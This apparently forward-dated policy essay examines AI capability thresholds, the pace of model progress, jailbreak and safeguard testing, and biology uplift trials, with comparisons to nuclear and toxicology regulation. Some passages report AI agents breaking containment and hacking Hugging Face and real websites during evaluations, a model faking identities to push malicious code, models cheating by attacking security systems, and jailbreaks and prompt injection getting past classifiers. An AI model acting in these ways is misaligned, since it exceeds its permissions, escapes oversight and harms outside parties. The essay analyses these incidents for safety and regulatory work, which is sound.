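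| Period | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day government testing window | 21% | 10% |
| Six months between risk reports | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Two-year rat study or select agent review | 102-fold | 11-fold |

During a government test, the model being tested stays the same while the capabilities of the best models elsewhere grow by 21%, which is manageable. Even a well-designed two-year study of a model would be of little use, because hardly anyone would still be using the model when the study ended. The wording of a threshold can outlast many models, but evaluators need current tests to apply it.

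The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A doubling time 10% longer would give 67-fold growth in two years, and one 10% shorter would give 170-fold growth. The horizons are less certain than their growth rate. A systematic error in the estimates of how long people take, as large as the usual spread between people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At the present pace, a regulator who relied on those horizons would act about four months too early or too late.

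These figures don't measure harm. A hundredfold longer horizon doesn't make a model a hundred times as dangerous, and it may not make it a hundred times as useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

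The fast pace therefore applies mainly to tasks whose results a computer can check. These include most hacking and much of the programming involved in AI research, the two areas where models have put the most pressure on written thresholds.

Forecasts also seem to go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. But the interval around METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been far short of the forecast or already well past it. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Results from the two sets are not directly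 comparable, but the original forecast may have been better than Cotra thought.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for the pace of AI progress, out of concern that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work falls behind. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet this threshold under Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to make as much progress in one year as it would in two at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration.

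A threshold on the rate of progress has an advantage over one set at a fixed level of capability, which models eventually surpass. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) recommends a common threshold of this kind and says it would fit what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already written about automated research.

But a change in the pace of progress takes time to detect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz treats 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index as about a month of progress, or 18 points a year. Suppose the company's best score had been rising by 9 points a year and the pace then doubled to 18. After three months, the best model would be only 2.25 points above the old trend. For comparison, the interval around GPT-5.2's score on Epoch's public index is 8 points wide. The company might need most of a year to be confident that anything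 had changed, and the research behind the change would have happened before the pace doubled.

Anthropic deals with this delay by counting the threshold as met when it expects a doubling, even if it hasn't observed one yet. DOE contractors do something similar when they categorise a nuclear facility by the largest inventory it will hold. But a contractor can limit that inventory, whereas Anthropic has to predict how capable its next models will be.

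In its August 2026 risk report, which covered models up to July 15, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. It was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). METR read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

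On November 2, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, citing its overall pace and "what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

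Meanwhile, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating the acceleration by interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the numbers. Scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

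METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. That share would satisfy the requirement in Anthropic's policy that automation be a substantial cause, but it is unclear whether the pace has doubled, because a factor of two lies well inside the interval. The answer also depends on the baseline. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and METR acknowledges that the historical rate it used may have been unusually slow.

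People who read the same evidence reached different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged in a personal capacity, and without seeing the unredacted report, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimates rose during the autumn from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then to 1.9. The last increase came from including unreleased models that Anthropic used internally. Someone who looked only at public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed. A regulator without access to unreleased models might therefore fail to notice that this threshold had been crossed.

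Meeting the threshold did not immediately stop anything, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy describes plans to record critical AI development work and to use AI to look for threats from both human and AI insiders. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This reservation is understandable, since a company that slows its research while its competitors do not may fall behind, but it leaves the threshold with a much weaker consequence than a DOE hazard category has.

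### Cyber thresholds

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic described the ability to automate sophisticated and destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk, but said the exact threshold and necessary safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, without defining either, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Anthropic continued to test models for cyber skills, but the policy no longer tied any safeguards to the results.

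Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat one of AISI's cyber ranges, a small simulated network with weak defences.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set two cyber thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has an equivalent of Critical. The same model could be subject to the strictest requirements at OpenAI and no cyber requirements under Anthropic's policy.

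On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the previous night, after several days of tests. This uncertainty was enough to trigger precautions, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

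OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and described its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen material about those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Specialists then gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

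The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI's public account of the expert tests describes one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge whether the evidence was enough. It chose the stricter rating, which is the safer way to err when the wording is too vague to decide the case.

AISI's own tests later supported the rating. On December 1, it reported that GPT-6 Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest range in every run they completed. AISI had hardened this network and had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on it. The median cost of an attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The models had some advantages that a real attacker might lack: AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so,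 in about eight months, models had gone from their first success on an AISI range, a weakly defended network, to succeeding in every completed run on the hardest one. AISI now needs a harder range to measure whether the next model is more capable.

Passing a capability threshold did not by itself prevent a release, because OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a Critical model with adequate safeguards. By the end of September, OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. According to its safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date on September 1, so good results for one version evidently did not guarantee good results for the next, even within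 the same model family. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

### Harm during testing

That summer, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their containment while running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and compromised systems at Hugging Face. The harm to an outside company occurred during the evaluation, before anyone had to decide about a release.

OpenAI's framework handled this possibility poorly because it requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. OpenAI says that Astra was the first model it rated Critical and that Astra was not involved, so this requirement had not yet applied to the models that carried out the attack. Based on later tests, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident.

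In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all the training and test runs in which models used tools, concentrating on those it considered most dangerous. After the incident, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. It now monitors all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

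The reference to Sol is itself a threshold, defined by comparison with an existing model. It is easier to apply than a phrase like "many hardened systems", but someone still has to decide whether a new model is as capable as Sol if it is better at some tasks and worse at others.

OpenAI also built a test based on the incident. It gave models an impossible or very hard hacking task and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, unless Astra was just better at recognising the trap.

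In a review prompted by the events at OpenAI, Anthropic found that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one of its evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic relies on its ability to notice misbehaviour but failed to notice this at the time. Three incidents in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, so a trial of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including one. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during an AISI test to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. AISI has found no evidence that this caused real-world harm.

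In toxicology, the rats and the chemical stay in the laboratory, and technicians follow precautions set before the study starts. AI evaluators often have to decide on containment before they know how capable the model is. Astra's large improvement over Sol shows how quickly precautions based on the last model's results can become inadequate. It would be safer to contain each new model as though it had already passed the next threshold, and relax the precautions when tests show that they are unnecessary.

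### Learning or retreat

By version 3.2 of its policy, Anthropic no longer named in advance the tests that would show a model had passed a biological or chemical threshold. A good argument for that change is that tests saturate, models learn to recognise them, and evaluators find better ones, so a company that tied itself to a test from 2024 might have to keep using it long after it stopped being informative. On this view, revising a threshold is a normal part of learning about a new hazard. EPA has also changed its methods since it studied glyphosate, and people don't generally take that as proof of bad faith.

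The less generous reading is that companies loosen their commitments when keeping them becomes inconvenient. If Anthropic chooses the decisive test after seeing what a model can do, outsiders cannot say beforehand which result would oblige it to act. The company also reworded its threshold for new kinds of biological weapons. Mowshowitz notes that the threshold now covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, which is a reasonable main concern but leaves out other ways a model might help.

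Mowshowitz now takes such thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Mowshowitz would expect the developer to rewrite the threshold or work around it. If a model was obviously dangerous without technically crossing one, the developer would probably act as though it had. Mowshowitz thinks that both Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good release decisions. But thresholds were supposed to settle those decisions in advance, whereas good judgement at the time of release depends on who is in charge.

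Mowshowitz also concedes that companies must sometimes be able to relax a rule, because otherwise they would never adopt strict ones. That seems right, so relaxing a rule is not enough to condemn a change. Its timing and what replaces the old rule matter more.

By that standard, the cyber category is the clearest retreat. Anthropic removed it shortly before its own model set a new record on AISI's ranges, and did not replace it with another commitment to cyber safeguards. The category had never contained a working threshold, so the company gave up less than it might seem, but it did drop its promise to write one. The AI research threshold is a much better example of learning. Anthropic declared it met when the evidence was close enough that the company could have defended waiting, though the declaration placed little burden on it at first. OpenAI's response to Astra and Hugging Face was also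 mostly a tightening, and it delayed valuable training runs.

When a developer revises its policy, it could publish what the old version would have required for its current models. Readers would then see whether the revision released the developer from a duty it was about to face.

### Records that companies write or redact

Most of this history comes from the companies' own documents. They are good evidence of what a company promised and when it dropped the promise, since anyone can compare published versions of a policy. They are also fairly credible when a company admits something embarrassing. Anthropic told investors on November 2 that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that it had left some test runs unmonitored.

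The same documents are much weaker evidence that a risk is low. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report depended substantially on unpublished evidence, including the company's internal tests of research ability.

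A public summary can also mislead without being false. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but most readers would not have guessed that the company was so close. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the private version that the overall factor plausibly exceeded two. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

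Independent evaluators improve on this, but their access comes with conditions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted material. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry when the danger is that AI research moves too fast. But the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its November decision on expectations about such models, so outsiders cannot check the evidence that matters most to that decision.

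Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment for the work but used free access to Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. IAEA inspectors are in a stronger position because they enter nuclear sites under an agreement that the state has signed and can measure the material themselves.

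The outside evidence on OpenAI is similarly incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used until July 21 to monitor its internal agents. They found several, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the repairs.

A company can have good reasons to keep information from its competitors but none to keep it from the government. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress ask to see METR's full assessment, and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. A regulator with subpoena power could examine the forecasts behind the November decision in confidence and publish its own view of whether they justified the decision.

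## Tests of safeguards against users who try to defeat them

If a developer is allowed to release a dangerous model behind safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra, a capability threshold protects the public only as well as those safeguards do. Some users will work hard to defeat them.

### Accidents and attackers

Accident analysts multiply how often something happens by how much harm it does each time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) illustrates the method with cars. Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and about one in 300 killed someone:

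15,000,000 accidents a year × 1 death per 300 accidents = 50,000 deaths a year

The method works because drivers aren't trying to crash. Last year's crash frequency is a fair guide to next year's, and when engineers improve one junction, drivers don't seek out a more dangerous one.

Attackers can look for the weakest point in a safeguard. Suppose there are three ways past it, which succeed 1%, 2% and 40% of the time. An attacker who picks one at random succeeds (1 + 2 + 40) ÷ 3 ≈ 14% of the time, while one who knows the best route succeeds 40% of the time. An attacker who can try all three succeeds about 42% of the time if the attempts are independent.

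If the developer then closes the best route completely, an analyst who still assumes random choice will predict a success rate of 1%, because a third of attempts now go to the closed route. A deliberate attacker will switch to the next-best route and succeed 2% of the time, which is twice the prediction but still far below 40%. The size of the improvement depends on the second-best route. If that route had worked 35% of the time, closing the best one would only have reduced the attacker's success rate from 40% to 35%. If the developer had closed the 2% route instead, a deliberate attacker would still have succeeded 40% of the time.

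Safeguards can therefore have a low average failure rate even if one route past them is easy to use. The calculation assumes that attackers know which route is best, but many won't.

### Sabotage and bioterrorism

People who assess physical hazards ran into this problem decades ago. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and a team of about 60 spent three years on the 1975 reactor study and put the chance of a core melting at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They largely left out sabotage because they found no convincing way to estimate the probability that someone would attempt it. They believed that saboteurs would find it hard to cause an accident with large public consequences, but they didn't quantify that belief.

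Sabotage also undermines calculations of how often systems inside the plant will fail together. If two cooling systems each fail once in 1,000 demands, and they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands. That figure doesn't apply if a saboteur disables both, because the failures are no longer independent. Rasmussen's team worried about a milder version of this problem, in which a single event knocks out several systems at once, and regarded it as the most uncertain part of their work.

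Nuclear regulators specify an attacker, the *design basis threat*, and require each site to withstand it, rather than estimating how often attacks will happen. For American power plants, the attackers are defined as well-trained people who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an insider. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the details secret and stages mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years. Operators don't have to defend against a foreign army, because that is the government's job.

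A plant that passes can probably stop that attacker, but the test doesn't show whether it could stop a stronger one. Someone also has to choose which attacker to test against and revise that choice, as the commission did after September 11, 2001.

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism risk assessment in which experts assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised its mathematical mistakes, its use of models far more detailed than the data could support, and its treatment of terrorist behaviour. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* describes the last fault as a failure to consider terrorists as intelligent adversaries. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against one pathogen, an intelligent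 adversary may switch to another. Probabilities fixed beforehand don't account for that switch, so the assessment overstates the vaccine's benefit.

Defenders can also overestimate attackers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticizes bioterrorism risk assessments for concentrating on vulnerabilities and worst cases and paying little attention to what was known about real adversaries. A government that plans for a perfect attacker may spend heavily to close a route that no actual group could use.

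### Hours of expert effort

AI developers use several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run *classifiers*, separate AI systems that block harmful requests and answers. They also look for suspicious accounts and ban them. A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting forbidden answers despite these safeguards, and a *universal* jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests.

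AISI staff work with developers to test these safeguards by trying to defeat them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Defeating safeguards now takes more effort, at least in places. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours to get past the second's, which required a new attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. That figure comes from only two systems, and the 10-minute result mostly shows that one developer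 hadn't fixed a known problem.

Biology is the subject that developers defend best. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, a model that took about five hours to break on biology took about 10 minutes on other kinds of request. Times for the latest models from different developers ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a hard science exam accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in its robustness, and AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work each developer puts into its defences. Two models that cross the same capability threshold can therefore present quite different risks of misuse.

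In 2026, AISI's testers got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

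For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent. Jailbreaking did not seem to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

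OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The scoring in one of its tests is right for an adversary, because the attacker gets *n* attempts and can adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI ran this test without its classifiers, so the result understates the protection of the full system.

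An average per attempt makes a safeguard look much stronger. In one related kind of attack, an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user. Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% before. If attempts were independent, an attacker's probability of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts would have fallen from 98% to 19%. That is a real improvement, but the probability over 1,000 attempts would still be 88%.

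The closest thing these tests have to a unit is hours of expert effort. Similarly, a safe with an American TL-30 rating has resisted expert testers with power tools for 30 minutes of working time, so its owner knows how quickly the guards need to arrive. But a burglar who opens one safe has to start again on the next, while anyone who learns a working jailbreak can use it at once. The first break-in took seven hours, but later ones may take almost no time until the developer fixes the weakness.

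Automation is also reducing the time needed to defeat safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares the company's new automated attacker with human entrants in its bug bounties, which paid outsiders to get past its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. In February, AISI had also automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

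Developers benefit from this because they can find weaknesses before a release. But someone who had seen only the bounty results would have thought the classifiers were stronger than they were. And if a regulator required safeguards to survive 100 hours of expert attack, experts could do more in those hours as their tools improved. The requirement would become outdated much as compute thresholds have, though here attackers' methods improve along with developers'.

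### Routes around the safeguards

The US government once treated a single bypass as a reason to act against a model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model for trusted security organisations, with fewer safeguards. Three days later the government put both under export controls, after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

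Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including much weaker models of its own and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. The company says it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

The three-route calculation also applies here, with other companies' models as the remaining routes. For what the Amazon researchers had shown, the next-best route was apparently as good as the one Anthropic closed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, though it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. A bypass that unlocked something only Fable 5 could do would have been far more serious.

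Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since drafted a scale meant to capture the difference. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. One worked example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw before anyone knew of it would have scored high. The same jailbreak scores 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it would be awkward as a legal trigger because the score can change while the model and the jailbreak stay the same.

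Some of the weakest routes avoid the tested safeguards altogether. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ran a stream of contractors' conversations without its biological classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026. According to Mowshowitz, about 50,000 people took part, and the classifiers were off because the traffic carried a label meant for internal use. Separately, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs of that incident and considered the risk low. Its main worry about the mislabelled traffic was that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere.

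Mowshowitz remarks that there is a good chance that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers actually bypassed them. Jailbreak testing would not have revealed the contractor gap, because the testers were attacking a classifier that wasn't running on the contractor traffic. Anthropic also deliberately exempts some organisations from its classifiers after checking their legitimacy and security. Vaccine researchers may need that exemption, but each exemption makes the safeguard depend partly on an outside organisation's security.

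### Downloadable weights

All these repairs depended on the developer controlling access to the model. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within days of its release, train a new classifier, and restore access with the classifier in place. OpenAI could block the attacks that AISI reported. When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can make these repairs to the copies people have downloaded.

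AISI found open-weight models particularly hard to protect. Users can cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse, and they can leave out any classifier the developer supplied. The developer can't patch weaknesses in copies it doesn't host, see what people ask them, or ban anyone from using them.

Published weights therefore have no custodian like the DOE contractor, whom officials can order to move excess material out. Some physical hazards are widely scattered too, but a pesticide runs out a few seasons after a ban, even if thousands of farmers have it in their sheds. Using model weights doesn't deplete them, and each user can make more copies.

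A regulator can still make the developer test the model with every safeguard removed, as an attacker would have it, and forbid publication if the result crosses a threshold. It can also place duties on companies that rent out computing power, since the largest models need more hardware than most people own. But better elicitation may reveal a dangerous ability a year after publication, when no one can withdraw the model, so the decision to publish has to be right the first time.

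One possible safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Any copy of the weights would carry this safeguard. AISI cites early evidence that the technique can prevent harmful abilities while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise or effective it would be in practice. It seems much better suited to pathogens, where the dangerous literature is fairly specialised, than to hacking, which draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

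AISI doesn't expect safeguards to stop all misuse, even of models that developers keep on their own servers, because a given level of capability gets cheaper to build every year and eventually reaches someone who won't protect it. Safeguards are still worth improving because, if the strongest models are well defended, hospitals and software companies have time to prepare before criminals get cheap access to the same abilities. But a safeguard good enough for a release in January may provide little protection by the following January, even if it has held up well, because attackers can use another model.

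### Attacks that nobody has found

Rasmussen's team admitted in 1975 that they couldn't prove they had considered every accident, but they had good physical reasons to think they hadn't missed much. They had located all the significant radioactive material in a plant, and they understood what makes fuel melt. Even an accident missing from their list could cause a large release only if it melted the fuel.

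Nobody has a comparable argument for language models. If a model recognises 100,000 different tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. No known law rules out a successful attack among the rest. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for it, but the company said making any model fully robust was "probably impossible". In its roadmap, the company also says it cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

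Testers can roughly estimate how many jailbreaks they have missed by comparing their findings, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two teams work separately and each finds 20 jailbreaks, four of which are the same. Team B found a fifth of team A's jailbreaks, so it probably found about a fifth of all those that exist, which suggests a total of 20 × 20 ÷ 4 = 100. Together the teams know of 36. The true total is probably higher, because both teams find the easy jailbreaks first. Developers and AISI could publish the overlap between their findings without describing any attacks. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's August risk report as showing that AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels were, and doubts that even AISI is near the limit of what is possible.

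Since proof is not feasible, the design basis threat is the better model for a rule. A regulator could specify an attacker, for example five experts with a month, a stated computing budget and no inside help, and have evaluators stage that attack on every major version. AISI's tests already come close to this. Judging by the times AISI has published, most systems would fail, so the regulator would have to choose openly between blocking them and specifying a weaker attacker.

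Paid testers differ from real attackers in ways that bias the results in both directions. Three differences make a successful test overstate the danger. Testers are specialists, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Testers also don't risk arrest. And they usually stop once the model has answered, though the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a beginner to use.

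On the other hand, there are few testers and they work to a schedule. Anthropic's comparison used eight questions that the company chose, while attackers choose their own. Attackers can also steal an account, bribe an employee or split a job among several companies' models. And because developers fix the weaknesses that testers report, the ones that remain are those that testers tend to miss.

Developers have some evidence about real attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. According to WDBO, the people behind them included spyware vendors and state-sponsored propagandists, and some tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

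These cases show that people try to defeat safeguards. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Anthropic knows how many operations it caught but not how many it missed. The count would leave out a clever attacker who spread the work over many innocent-looking requests, and anyone who ran a downloaded model on their own computer.

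## Uplift trials and risk models for capabilities with good and harmful uses

A developer with a perfect safeguard would still have to decide which requests to block. Nuclear regulators have an easier version of this problem because nearly all civilian fuel falls below the 20% enrichment line. Some research and naval reactors use uranium above the line, but they are few enough for governments to deal with each one separately.

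The same AI capability can have both good and harmful uses. A programmer trying to repair a software flaw and a criminal trying to exploit it both have to find it first. Often both also want a working attack, which the programmer needs to confirm that the flaw is real and that the repair has closed it. The skill that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical is also one that any browser maker would pay for.

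Biology has the same overlap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an AI drug-discovery model that searched for molecules with low toxicity. When researchers reversed that objective, the model listed tens of thousands of candidate poisons, including known ones, within hours. A model that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity is useful both to vaccine designers and to anyone trying to make the virus more dangerous.

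Further enrichment makes uranium less suited to power stations and more suited to weapons, but a model that gets better at biology becomes more useful for both medicine and weapons. Because no level of skill separates the two uses, a regulator has to compare how much harm and how much good a model adds.

### A laboratory trial of novices

The best evidence on added harm in biology comes from uplift trials, which compare people who have AI models with people who don't. Benchmark results had made these trials urgent. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), but nobody knew whether a beginner could use that knowledge to do laboratory work.

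*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI models, but no other teaching. They were given a list of goals and an inventory of materials, including some they didn't need.

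The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. The middle three represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of those without (6.6%).

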